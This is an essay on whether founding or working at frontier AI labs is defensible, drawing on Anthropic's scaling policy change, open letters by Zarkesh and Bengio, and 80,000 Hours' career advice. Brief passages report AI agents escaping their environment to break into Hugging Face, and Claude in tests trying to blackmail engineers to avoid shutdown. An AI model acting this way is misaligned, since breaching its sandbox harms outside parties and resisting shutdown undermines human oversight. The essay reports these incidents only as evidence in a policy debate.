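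OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies in the following months of 2023 and 2024. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), counted 11 companies that have followed Anthropic, and found that these policies had served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The laws require developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic influenced its competitors in a way that an outside critic would have found hard to achieve.

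Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit for responsible scaling policies. Holden Karnofsky, who now works there, developed the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and pitched it to the labs, as he describes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). A leading lab had to go first, but another might have agreed to if Anthropic had not existed. Companies can also copy a policy without taking the care that is supposed to go with it.

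The policy did change what people at Anthropic worked on. In May 2025 the company activated stricter protections for its newest models, including programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made these protections so hard to evade without something like the policy. The protections needed help from many teams with different managers and priorities, and a public commitment gave those teams a common goal. He was unsure whether the result justified the effort.

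### The end of the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, co-founder Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A week earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei had admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits.

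Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change. It had expected that tests would show clearly when a model became dangerous, and that it could use the results to persuade governments and rivals to act. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower and more realistic studies did not show that the risk was high. Governments had also turned their attention to competitiveness. And the policy would eventually have required some protections that no company could provide alone, such as keeping the weights safe from the most capable state hackers.

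Karnofsky, who led the revision, had spent about a year pushing for it. He thought the old policy was distorting the company's judgment. If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic might have to stop work, so they were under great pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He did not think they had made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

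The new policy keeps the existing protections and adds a public list of nonbinding safety goals. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report on the risks from its models, including dangerous ones it uses only internally. If a competitor finds a more effective protection, Anthropic will try to match it, provided the cost is similar. The protections it thinks the whole industry needs are now recommendations.

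People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise. The first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. The written pledge was therefore always conditional. But a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had not described it as conditional in conversation, and Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression people got. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), accused the company of breaking promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

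Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favorably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a commitment the company would not keep. But they worried that companies which had copied the old policy would now feel free to weaken their own, without publishing more about their risks in return. Anthropic's example can presumably lower standards at other companies if it can raise them.

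The change weakens the case for founding a careful lab more than Anthropic's defenders allow. Karnofsky doesn't believe any frontier company will pause or slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, a careful lab will make the safety improvements that don't set it back much, which may be worth a good deal if the problem is moderately hard. But if the problem is very hard and the only safe course is to stop, the careful lab will probably keep going as long as the others do.

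### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for researchers. He left about three months before publishing an open letter in November 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that the founders were sincere and that the company attracts altruistic people. He objects to what their altruism leads them to do, a problem labelled "the paradox of competitive altruism" in the letter's web address.

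If people at Anthropic believe their lab is more likely than its rivals to do good, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead. They can then justify weakening a safety principle whenever it threatens their lead. Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Eventually it came to welcome faster progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He counts the end of the pledge to pause as another concession to competition.

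Jacob Coxon, another researcher who left this year and gave up his equity to do so, told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward, by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI, and by helping Chinese developers, who trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's. He worries more that Anthropic's hostility to its competitors and to China has made cooperation harder. The company justifies its speed by saying that it can't trust anyone else to lead. This gives it a reason to keep distrusting its competitors, because if OpenAI turned out to be reasonably trustworthy, Anthropic would find it harder to explain why it had to compete so intensely.

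Zarkesh noticed the same thing in himself. People who have built their lives around doing good find it very uncomfortable to think that their work may be harmful, and that possibility is harder to avoid when they think well of their competitors. He says he did not see how much his wishes had shaped his reasoning until he had left.

The letter also cites OpenAI's recent publication of figures on how well its successive models predict text. Labs normally guard such figures closely, but OpenAI offered them as a possible basis for agreeing on how fast to go. According to IT之家, Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch" and criticised Amodei for giving it a single sentence in an essay. He argued that Anthropic could hardly lead by example after alienating the companies it wanted to influence. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) made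 the same point, that without trust between labs, Anthropic's standards may have little effect beyond Anthropic.

This objection is more serious than the general complaint that a new lab adds a competitor, because it concerns the influence that was supposed to justify the lab. Race models treat a founder's distrust of rivals as fixed, but Zarkesh thinks founding a careful lab can increase that distrust.

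However, his evidence is mostly what he saw and heard, and he doesn't estimate how much Anthropic sped anything up. The distrust may also be justified, because Anthropic's founders had worked with Altman for years before they left, and Zarkesh himself says there are historical reasons for their attitude. He also concedes that OpenAI may have proposed a measure that suits OpenAI, and that a model's accuracy at predicting text is only a rough guide to how much harm it can do.

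Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit. It has published valuable alignment research, worked with politicians on regulation and done much to make people aware of the risks. More recently, it has brought outside evaluators into the company, delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model and moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. He calls these "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". The delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic will always prioritize its lead. But Anthropic made these sacrifices when several labs were publicly calling for slower progress, so rivals were less likely to take full advantage of them.

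In the letter, he argues against the reasons for founding Anthropic and criticizes how it has behaved, but he does not want it to close. He thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to influence how AI develops, and that it no longer needs to think badly of its competitors to justify existing.

### What the founders did before, and what can hold them to their word

According to Anthropic's own history, members of its founding team discovered scaling laws and led the effort to train GPT-3. Critics argue that this work at OpenAI did so much to start the race that no later safety research could make up for it. The work also weakens the claim that powerful AI was coming anyway, since the founders helped make that true. Google and the large Chinese companies did not fully commit to large language models until ChatGPT showed that people wanted them. According to these critics, Amodei argued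 at OpenAI that a careful group should build bigger models as fast as possible and hold back their release, which is close to the argument he later used for Anthropic.

Carlsmith agrees that Anthropic's researchers played a meaningful part in speeding up AI. But the founders did that harm as OpenAI employees, and they could not undo it by the time they left. This record is a good reason to doubt their judgment about the effects of their work, but a weaker reason to think that starting Anthropic made things worse. It also suggests that a senior employee can do as much damage as a founder.

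Anthropic showed some restraint early on. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the meantime. Some early investors got the impression that Anthropic had committed to staying behind the frontier, but it later stopped doing so. Carlsmith thinks breaking such a commitment would count against the company, but he distinguishes that from being sincerely reluctant to advance the frontier and then doing so because of circumstances.

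In *Anthropic*, a short critique of *Core views on AI safety*, Matuschak noted that the founders had said nothing about incentives. Matuschak argued that founders, funders, staff and the company would all gain enormously from going faster, so a claim that they would resist doing so needed a much fuller defence.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main answer to this. A commenter on Carlsmith's post understood that the trust controlled three of the five board seats by November 2024, and that investors therefore could not dismiss Amodei by themselves, though a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust first. Critics object that Anthropic has not published its agreement with investors, so outsiders can't tell how much power the trust's directors have. Carlsmith criticised the company for having had departing staff sign secret non-disparagement agreements,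 which it no longer does.

Anthropic has been more helpful on regulation than most of its competitors, but less helpful than its arguments would suggest. When California considered a safety law in 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to drop penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet led to harm. Williams and Freund point out that a company that says it can't slow down alone has every reason to press for rules that slow everyone down, and they think Anthropic has done less of this than its position calls for.

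The board voted unanimously for the 2026 policy. Its members may have been right, but the vote shows that the structure the founders built could not hold the company to a pledge once its leaders had decided against it. Under the new policy, the board and the trust must approve any decision to go ahead that is based partly on a comparison with the risks competitors are already creating. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outsiders review its risk reports only in special cases. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, was an employee who had joined full-time in January 2025, about four years after the company began.

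## The view that employees are not excused

Amodei at OpenAI and Karnofsky at Anthropic were employees senior enough to shape what their labs did. Some critics hold ordinary researchers and engineers responsible too, because no founder could train a frontier model without them.

### What a lab is without its staff

A lab can lose a founder and carry on, as OpenAI did without Musk and DeepMind without Suleyman. But if most of a lab's researchers and engineers left, it would still have money and computers but hardly anyone who knew how to train the next model. It could not replace them quickly, because few people have the skill. Labs pay many of these people hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and some of them millions.

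Researchers' bargaining power may not last. They still have to give AI ideas and direction, according to 不懂经 (2026) in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left leading labs. If models learn to supply the ideas and direction themselves, a lab will lose much less when a researcher quits, so refusing to work for one has the most effect now.

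Staff also know the work is dangerous, because their employers tell them so. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that labs could not responsibly keep going at full speed for much longer, because none of them was good enough yet at aligning and monitoring its models (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The month before, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from their intended environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

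Many employees say the same. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,300 signatories by September. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes many former colleagues as terrified by the risks of what they are building. Evan Hubinger, Benton's manager at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%.

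An engineer who joins now can hardly claim not to know that AI is dangerous, but may not believe that their own job makes it more so. The eight people in the New York Magazine interviews knew about the danger before they joined, and some joined because of it. Their trust in the companies' leaders changed later. Carlsmith took a job at Anthropic even though he believed that the company might help to destroy humanity's future. People can also know about a risk for years without giving it much thought. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had at first found lab work much like other mathematical research and felt he could leave the strategy to others.

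### Bengio's letter

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, was one of the advisers OpenAI announced in 2015. In October 2026 he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He begins by saying that for a long time he played down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a solution in time. He now calls this motivated reasoning. When ChatGPT came out, he realised that the field was much further ahead than he had assumed, and he decided to devote his life to reducing the risks.

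He asks employees to examine their own reasons just as honestly. He thinks safety work at the labs is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He had just briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents, and says that Altman and Amodei gave speeches very similar to his, but he does not think they have acted accordingly. He accepts that shareholders and rivals constrain them, but rejects the argument that America must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's claim that only it would use such AI morally. He writes that no country or company is ready, and he does not expect governments to regulate in time. He therefore concludes that anyone who truly puts safety first should leave.

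Bengio says he is not judging those who stay. He grants that they have real reasons, especially that insiders have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to bring about change. But if that access is valuable enough, some people who put safety first ought to stay, so his advice cannot be right for everyone he addresses. He also tells people who think the race will happen regardless that everybody has a choice, which is true of each employee, but one employee's choice does not stop the race.

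Bengio's case depends a good deal on what people would do after leaving. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit lab in Montreal, in June 2025 with $30 million, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. Fortune (2026) explained in January that LawZero's core model would have no goals of its own and would only make honest predictions about the world. Developers could build more capable systems on top of it, or use it to check what other companies' AI agents do. In October 2026 Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to the work, and Bengio says LawZero has a plan to secure billions more. He tells the researchers that it lacks time "and people like you".

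So Bengio is asking other labs' employees to join a lab he founded. Like Anthropic's founders, he expects to build powerful AI more safely than the companies already doing it. He points out that LawZero answers to no shareholders, but neither did OpenAI when it began. The design of its AI is a better reason to trust LawZero, because a model without goals has no motive to deceive anyone. Critics doubt that the design would work as well in practice, and think it may arrive too late because the frontier moves fast and keeping up is expensive. Someone could also turn a very accurate predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal.

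LawZero is probably not a frontier lab yet, since $200 million might not pay for one frontier-sized model. With billions, it could become a frontier lab. Bengio evidently does not think that founding or working in an AI lab is always wrong. He objects to particular companies and to the race between them.

### The case against taking the job

Several software engineers have asked another critic whether to work at a frontier lab, and the critic always says no. The critic argues that a lab's main output is research that brings superhuman AI closer, and that no lab is on course to make such AI safe. In the critic's view, joining one is therefore likely to be among the worst mistakes a person can make.

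Some engineers reply that they would do only safety research, and that the labs have the best models, computers and colleagues for it. The critic is glad that labs have done some landmark safety research, but thinks they put vastly more effort into making AI powerful and will use safety findings for that purpose whenever they can. In the critic's view, one more researcher would not substantially improve the odds.

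The critic is also unpersuaded by other reasons for joining. An employee who hopes to warn outsiders needs access that labs will probably reserve for senior people, can usually give such a warning only once, and may wait too long for evidence that would convince them. An employee who hopes to steer the lab has to gain influence without adopting its outlook, and then push against its financial interests. Many safety-minded people left OpenAI because they lacked support or wanted to do better work elsewhere. Gaining experience is a poor reason too, because anyone a frontier lab would hire as a researcher can probably already do good research somewhere else. The critic suggests policy organisations and independent research groups instead, including METR, the nonprofit that Benton left Anthropic to join.

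People are harder to excuse for joining a dangerous project when they could easily have earned a living with the same skills elsewhere.

But the critic seems inconsistent. If one more safety researcher hardly matters, one more capabilities researcher should hardly matter either, and joining would be a small mistake. The critic could answer that each improvement in capabilities brings the danger a little closer, while half a solution to alignment may be worth very little when superhuman AI arrives. That is plausible if alignment is extremely hard, but if it is only moderately hard, partial progress could prevent some disasters.

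A tiny change in the odds can also matter a great deal when so many lives are at stake. So to rule out safety jobs at the labs, a critic has to show that the researchers would do more good elsewhere or that their work does harm, not just that each of them does little good.

### How safety research helps a lab grow

In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that such research at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind does more harm than good. Ellen thinks the safety researchers trying to contain these labs' systems cannot catch up with the engineers who keep making those systems more complicated and connecting them to more of the world. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help the labs make better products, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Managers can move staff to work they never signed up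 for, and fire those who refuse. A lab that looks serious about safety also finds it easier to recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

Critics call this last effect safety-washing, and it can happen whether or not the research works. Suppose ten respected safety researchers at a lab lead five engineers to believe the lab is responsible, and those engineers join its capabilities team instead of leaving the field. The safety researchers have helped make AI more powerful without working on a model themselves. They may deserve little blame, because they meant to do the opposite.

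Zarkesh describes Anthropic as a company that attracts altruistic people, which gives this argument some support. Somebody who would never work for an openly reckless company might join one with a famous safety team. But nobody has counted how many people join labs because of their safety teams, and Ellen offers little evidence beyond examples of the labs' slogans. Ellen also repeats a rumour that Google managers had made DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on Gemini models, but admits to having no confirmation.

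Ellen thinks 80,000 Hours makes the problem worse by listing lab jobs on a job board for people who want to do good. After Ellen complained, 80,000 Hours removed one engineering job that looked more like capabilities work than the original advertisement had suggested. A staff member replied that the organization disagreed about safety research, and that even a job outside safety could be the best next step for some readers.

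Another reply was that if careful people turn these jobs down, less careful ones will take them, and the safety-washing will continue slightly less effectively. Ellen would accept that, and would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" at the labs. This makes sense only if many people act together, because one researcher who declines a job barely affects a lab's reputation, while a public refusal by most of the people who care about AI safety might damage it badly.

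Labs have also lent credibility to the people warning about them. People found it easier to take seriously the idea that AI might kill everyone once the heads of the leading companies said it too. Anthropic's tests, in which Claude sometimes tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, gave campaigners some of their most memorable evidence. Nobody knows whether this added credibility matters more than the help safety teams give labs with recruitment and lobbying. Ellen's argument gives safety researchers a good reason to watch how their employers use their work, but it does not establish that the researchers do more harm than good.

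### Blaming everyone who works there

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who posts on LessWrong as geoffreymiller, wants people to treat work at the labs as a moral disgrace. He has called for stigma "right now, of everyone associated with AGI/ASI development" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). He expects regulation to come too slowly and argues that outsiders can take away developers' prestige, though not their salaries or shares. He rules out violence. In one comment he urged people to call the industry's leaders, staff, funders and lobbyists evil, and to offer them redemption later if they blew the whistle and joined the fight against superintelligence. He makes no general exception for safety staff because he regards much of their work as well-paid public relations.

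Miller's *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023) describes how such a backlash might work but takes no position on whether it would be good. He expects it to cut off talent first. He thinks most AI researchers might leave if friends and relatives shunned them, because they are used to admiration and could earn high salaries in cybersecurity or computer games. He also thinks effective laws depend on stigma, because police and soldiers will not use force against AI developers unless they believe the law is righteous. His precedents include the campaigns against slavery, chemical weapons and landmines.

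A critic on LessWrong replied that campaigns against harmful technologies had nearly always targeted companies, executives and politicians, so nobody knew whether shaming researchers would work. The critic also thought shaming them would backfire while the movement was small, because bystanders forced to choose between two hostile groups tend to side with the more familiar one. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, one of the people Miller hoped to deter, also doubted that shaming would work. Several others agreed with Miller that lab employees were taking part in something terrible, but wanted to condemn the work without calling everyone who did it evil.

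A more serious difficulty is that stigma may first drive out the employees who worry most about safety. Miller himself observes in his essay that researchers in fields with a long history of stigma have become a self-selected group, disagreeable and thick-skinned. The same could happen at AI labs. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 employees worry a lot about safety, and stigma drives out half of them and 5% of the rest. The lab loses 140 people, or 14% of its staff, and the share who worry falls from 20% to 12%. This makes the world safer only if losing the labour reduces risk by more than losing the caution increases it. A lab with a larger share of worried employees than its competitors would also lose a larger share of its staff, giving the less careful labs an advantage.

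Some recent departures fit this pattern. Benton worked on safety at Anthropic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and wrote that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. But Coxon, who also left, was a capabilities researcher, and journalists pay more attention to people who resign on principle than to those who leave quietly. All three also seem to have acted on their own judgment, so their departures are weak evidence of how public contempt would affect employees.

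The effect probably depends on how strong the stigma is. Mild disapproval mostly influences people who already have doubts. In 2023 Miller imagined much harsher stigma, with spouses filing for divorce and landlords refusing to rent. That would drive away even people who cared nothing about AI risk, so the labs might have far fewer staff. But stigma is unlikely to become so strong until most of the public already agrees, and by then it should be easier to pass a law. Until then, blaming all staff alike seems more likely to change who works at the labs than to stop the work.

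Bengio's appeal has a similar problem, since people who do not put safety first have no reason to heed it. At least he offers people who do put safety first somewhere to continue their work. Miller has softened his position, largely agreeing with another LessWrong user that the consequences should fall on people responsible for building superintelligence, and not on everyone associated with it. A stigma on capabilities work alone would deter some recruits without punishing an employee who moved from capabilities to safety.

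### Whether staff are level with founders

None of these critics has shown that a typical employee does as much harm as a founder. A lab depends on its staff as a whole, but not necessarily on each of them. OpenAI would be in serious trouble if half its employees left, but if only one did, the others would usually manage. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues suggested that a large workforce can add more risk than a founder even though each member adds far less.

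Miller comes closest to blaming staff and founders equally, because he is willing to call both evil. But he directs his most personal accusations at Altman and Amodei, who he says betrayed AI safety for billions of dollars. Bengio also criticises the chief executives for doing too little about a risk they often discuss, and asks their employees to make their own choice.

The view is most convincing when it claims only that a founder's greater guilt does not lessen anyone else's, since blame is not a fixed amount to be divided among them. Engineers who think their lab's founder was reckless to start it have less excuse for making its models more powerful, because they already accept that the project is dangerous. They need some other justification for staying, such as that their work makes the lab less dangerous than it would be without them.

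## The view that it depends on the job

A lab's staff do not all have the same effect, so one answer may not cover them all. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who joined Anthropic in 2025, and 80,000 Hours think a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm. Whether a particular employee does good depends mostly on the job.

### Pushing against the organisation

Carlsmith begins with a presumption against joining a harmful organisation. As a first approximation, new employees should expect to make it slightly better at what it already does, so if it makes the world more dangerous, they probably will too. But a particular job can also reduce the danger, sometimes by enough to outweigh this default effect.

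Suppose a lab adds two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and one safety researcher makes the lab 0.01% more effective, perhaps because customers like a better-behaved model. Before counting any benefit from the research, the researcher adds two in a million to the risk. If the research lowers the risk by five in a million, the researcher does good on balance, although the lab does a great deal of harm. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate.

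Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but he does not think this decides whether he should work there. He knows people who work on safety at organisations he considers much more likely to be harmful, and his intuition is that they are right to do so. He also warns that anyone who reasons this way has to look at the particular case and allow for bias.

A job meant to reduce risk can turn out not to reduce it much, while the employee still makes the lab a little stronger. Carlsmith's own job is a good example. He went to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. But most of the danger from misaligned AI may come from systems that disobey such a document, and it is easy to write that an AI must not take over the world. Carlsmith gave this objection some weight, but he took the job because he thought it suited him unusually well and he expected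 to learn a lot from seeing a lab up close.

### Whether good results are enough

A job might do good on balance and still be wrong to take. Most people think it would be wrong to kill one person and use the organs to save five. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* starts from this example and advises against careers that directly cause serious harm, even for the sake of a greater good. Such work may violate people's rights, damage the character of the person doing it, and become more acceptable to others as a result. People tend to overestimate the good they will do, especially when they stand to gain money or status, and there is often a harmless job that is almost as useful. The exceptions are emergencies, as when Oskar Schindler ran factories that supplied the German army and used them to save 1,200 of his Jewish workers.

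According to 80,000 Hours, many people think doing serious harm is permissible if the benefits are about 100 times larger, though some would accept 10 times and others would want more than 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough. The safety researcher in the example prevents 2.5 times as much risk as they add, and the added risk is a side effect, so the job seems permissible. But according to a stricter checklist in the same article, it is probably best to refuse a job that harms people who have not consented unless the benefits are at least 100 times the harms, and nobody asked the public to consent to the risks of AI.

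In 2023, 80,000 Hours said it did not know how jobs that advance AI fitted into this framework. One complication was that failing to prevent a catastrophe might be about as bad as causing one. The lack of consent seems a fairly weak objection to safety researchers' work, because the people exposed to the extra risk are also the people the research protects, and most of them would presumably accept the exchange. It is a stronger objection to engineers speeding up AI now to gain experience for safety work later, because the harm comes first and they may never do the safety work.

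Carlsmith also asks whether people should act on the policy they would want everyone like them to follow. One worried engineer's resignation would hardly slow a lab down, but a thousand might. Under some theories of rational choice, known as decision theories, people should choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons as they do.

Carlsmith discusses this mainly as an argument that Anthropic should shut down. The AI race may resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by competing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither competed. He replies that the competitors who intend to go ahead regardless are not reasoning as Anthropic would, so Anthropic can infer nothing about their choices from its own.

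An Anthropic employee who works on capabilities applied similar reasoning to their own job in 2025. They saw speeding up AI as a downside of the work, and would probably have quit if many people at other labs had felt the same way and been willing to act on it. They did not believe this was the case. There is more reason to doubt that belief now that more than a thousand lab employees have signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni count 394 signatories who worked at OpenAI. But signing a petition is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job, so it is weak evidence that the signatories would leave if others did.

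### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours published its review of lab jobs in June 2023, revised it substantially in August 2024 and has made only small changes since. It thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at a frontier lab, including those in sales, fundraising and human resources, speed up the arrival of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly). A smaller group of jobs mainly reduces risk, and 80,000 Hours thinks some of these are among the most valuable jobs anyone could do.

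80,000 Hours' rule of thumb is not to do work "where a primary effect is to accelerate progress to transformative AI". It allows exceptions because the good effects of such work sometimes outweigh the bad. A trustworthy lab might also help prevent a catastrophe, in which case almost any job there could be useful. But 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid jobs other than risk-reducing ones unless they trust the lab's leaders and structures enough to "feel awesome" about the lab being a force for good.

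The first version, from 2023, was milder. 80,000 Hours already thought that advancing AI was probably harmful overall, but it expected many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, to be harmless or even beneficial. It warned mainly about work that makes very large models cheaper to train, and about marketing and fundraising. It also presented the chance to shape a lab's approach to safety as an advantage of working there. By 2024, it thought this chance should not be a big reason for taking a job. It had also added a list of worrying events at OpenAI, including the departure of senior safety staff who had reportedly not received the computing power the company had publicly promised them.

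In July 2026, 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that the board would no longer list senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager now thinks transformative AI could quite plausibly arrive within five years, whereas the review of lab jobs still refers to the next few decades. If the manager is right, safety jobs are more urgent, but acceleration also uses up a larger share of the remaining time. The case for taking a capabilities job to gain experience also gets weaker, because someone who spends two years learning might have only three years to use what they learned, rather than 20.

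### Eleven experts who disagreed

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* contains one of the surveys behind the review. The organisation asked 22 well-informed people, chosen partly because their views differed, whether someone who wants to reduce the risks of AI should consider jobs that advance it. Eleven replied, and their answers show how far apart thoughtful people were, though not what most experts think.

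Expert 3 thought that capabilities work mainly hastens the destruction of everything, and that this far outweighs the benefits of working inside a lab. Expert 5 thought it unacceptable to publish advances or otherwise draw more people and money into the field. By contrast, Expert 10 thought that people worried too much about speeding up AI, since one engineer usually has a small effect and could easily outweigh it by strengthening a lab's safety work or gaining useful skills. Expert 8 tried to estimate the effect. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would increase the total by 1/6,000.

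For several of the others, the answer depended on the job. Expert 1 thought that a junior engineer would probably gain more in skills than they added in danger, but opposed jobs that involve raising money for a lab or hyping its results. Expert 4 would accept a capabilities job as a way of learning, provided the person kept up with people who worry about AI, but thought that a job taken to persuade the lab to take the risks more seriously was worthwhile only if it was very senior. Expert 6 judged a project by whether it removed an obstacle to AGI, for instance by making large models more efficient to train, and thought the label "capabilities" was a poor guide to whether it was harmful. Most student projects do not remove such an obstacle.

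Much of the disagreement is about how valuable extra time before AGI is. Expert 3 imagined an alignment problem that would take 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, in a world that survives for only five years after AGI arrives. If progress is steady, researchers can solve half the problem in those five years, but they have to solve the other half beforehand, which takes ten years. For each year sooner that AGI arrives, they solve a twentieth less of the problem. Expert 8 did not think that getting AGI sooner reduced safety much, and cared more about having the right people in influential positions when it came. Someone who agrees with Expert 3 about time will find very few capabilities jobs acceptable, however small one engineer's effect is.

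Expert 8's fraction also counts every conference author equally. Expert 9 replied, in effect, that AI talent is extremely concentrated and that the best researchers account for a large part of all progress. By that reasoning, the researchers labs most want to hire have the weakest grounds for calling their own contribution negligible.

### Why a founder's case is different

Expert 8 added that the argument from small effects does not apply to "big actors, like significant labs or funders". Founders differ from employees not only in the size of their effects but also in what they produce. An employee produces a piece of research, a security system or a sales campaign, and one can consider its effects separately from those of the rest of the lab. A founder's main product is the lab itself, which includes the safety team but also the sales department and the people who train the next model.

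In the earlier example, the lab added two percentage points of risk, and the researcher had to make up for 0.01% of that. A founder without whom the lab would not exist has to make up for all of it, 10,000 times as much. So a founder can hardly say that the lab is harmful but founding it was good. If the lab instead reduces the risk, the founder can take far more credit than the researcher.

A cofounder might do only safety research from the day the lab opens. That research does as much good as it would if an employee had done it. But if the cofounder's reputation attracted the first investors and staff, the cofounder also helped to produce everything the lab went on to do. Resigning would not undo that, because the lab would carry on, whereas safety researchers who resign at least stop making it stronger. If the lab would have started the same way without this person, "cofounder" is only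 a title, and it makes more sense to judge them as an early employee.

An engineer can end up in much the same position as a founder. Suppose an engineer finds a way to train models with half the computing power, and the whole lab adopts it. The method makes every later model stronger, including models the engineer would never have wanted built. The engineer can't take it back, and rivals will probably learn about it. Whether it does good depends almost entirely on what the lab and its rivals do.

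Expert 11 considered the extreme case of an employee whose insight would bring AGI six months sooner, and thought that telling the employer would probably be harmful. But the expert pointed out that the employee could keep quiet, and still thought capabilities jobs at a major lab were worthwhile for people who help labs trust each other. Few engineers seem likely to withhold the best idea of their careers, though, especially when they are paid to come up with ideas.

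A useful test for any job is whether the work would still help if the lab turned out to be more reckless than expected. Protecting a model's weights from theft passes, according to 80,000 Hours, while working in communications clearly fails. In a discussion of whether to stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, one of its staff explained that even a company that cared nothing about safety would let its security team do the work properly, because it would not want competitors to get its models. Founding a lab nearly always fails, since the founder would have created the reckless lab. The work of the engineer with the new training method fails too.

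### Doubts about the safety jobs

Safety work can speed up AI, as training models on human feedback did. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers the risk even so, though it notes that people disagree sharply about which research does. Expert 6 supported this guess by arguing that training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful but hardly improves its understanding of the world, which many researchers regard as a main source of the danger. But more useful models attract more investment, which pays for larger ones. Expert 8 pointed out that even a pure improvement in safety can backfire if it hides the signs of a deeper problem, or persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Researchers therefore need to consider how the lab will use each project, even in a job labelled "safety".

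People who work at a lab may get worse at asking whether their job does harm. Expert 1 noticed that people at labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and put this down largely to wishful thinking and conformity. Expert 4 could imagine someone joining a lab to learn, making friends there and deciding that the risk was overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. High pay also makes it harder to leave. 80,000 Hours suggests keeping friends outside the company and being ready to quit, and in 2023 it recommended having enough savings to live on for six to twelve months. Carlsmith published his main views before he joined a lab, which makes it easier for him and others to notice if those views drift. But he did not want to promise never to move closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. These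 precautions probably help, although someone whose views have already drifted may no longer see the need for them.

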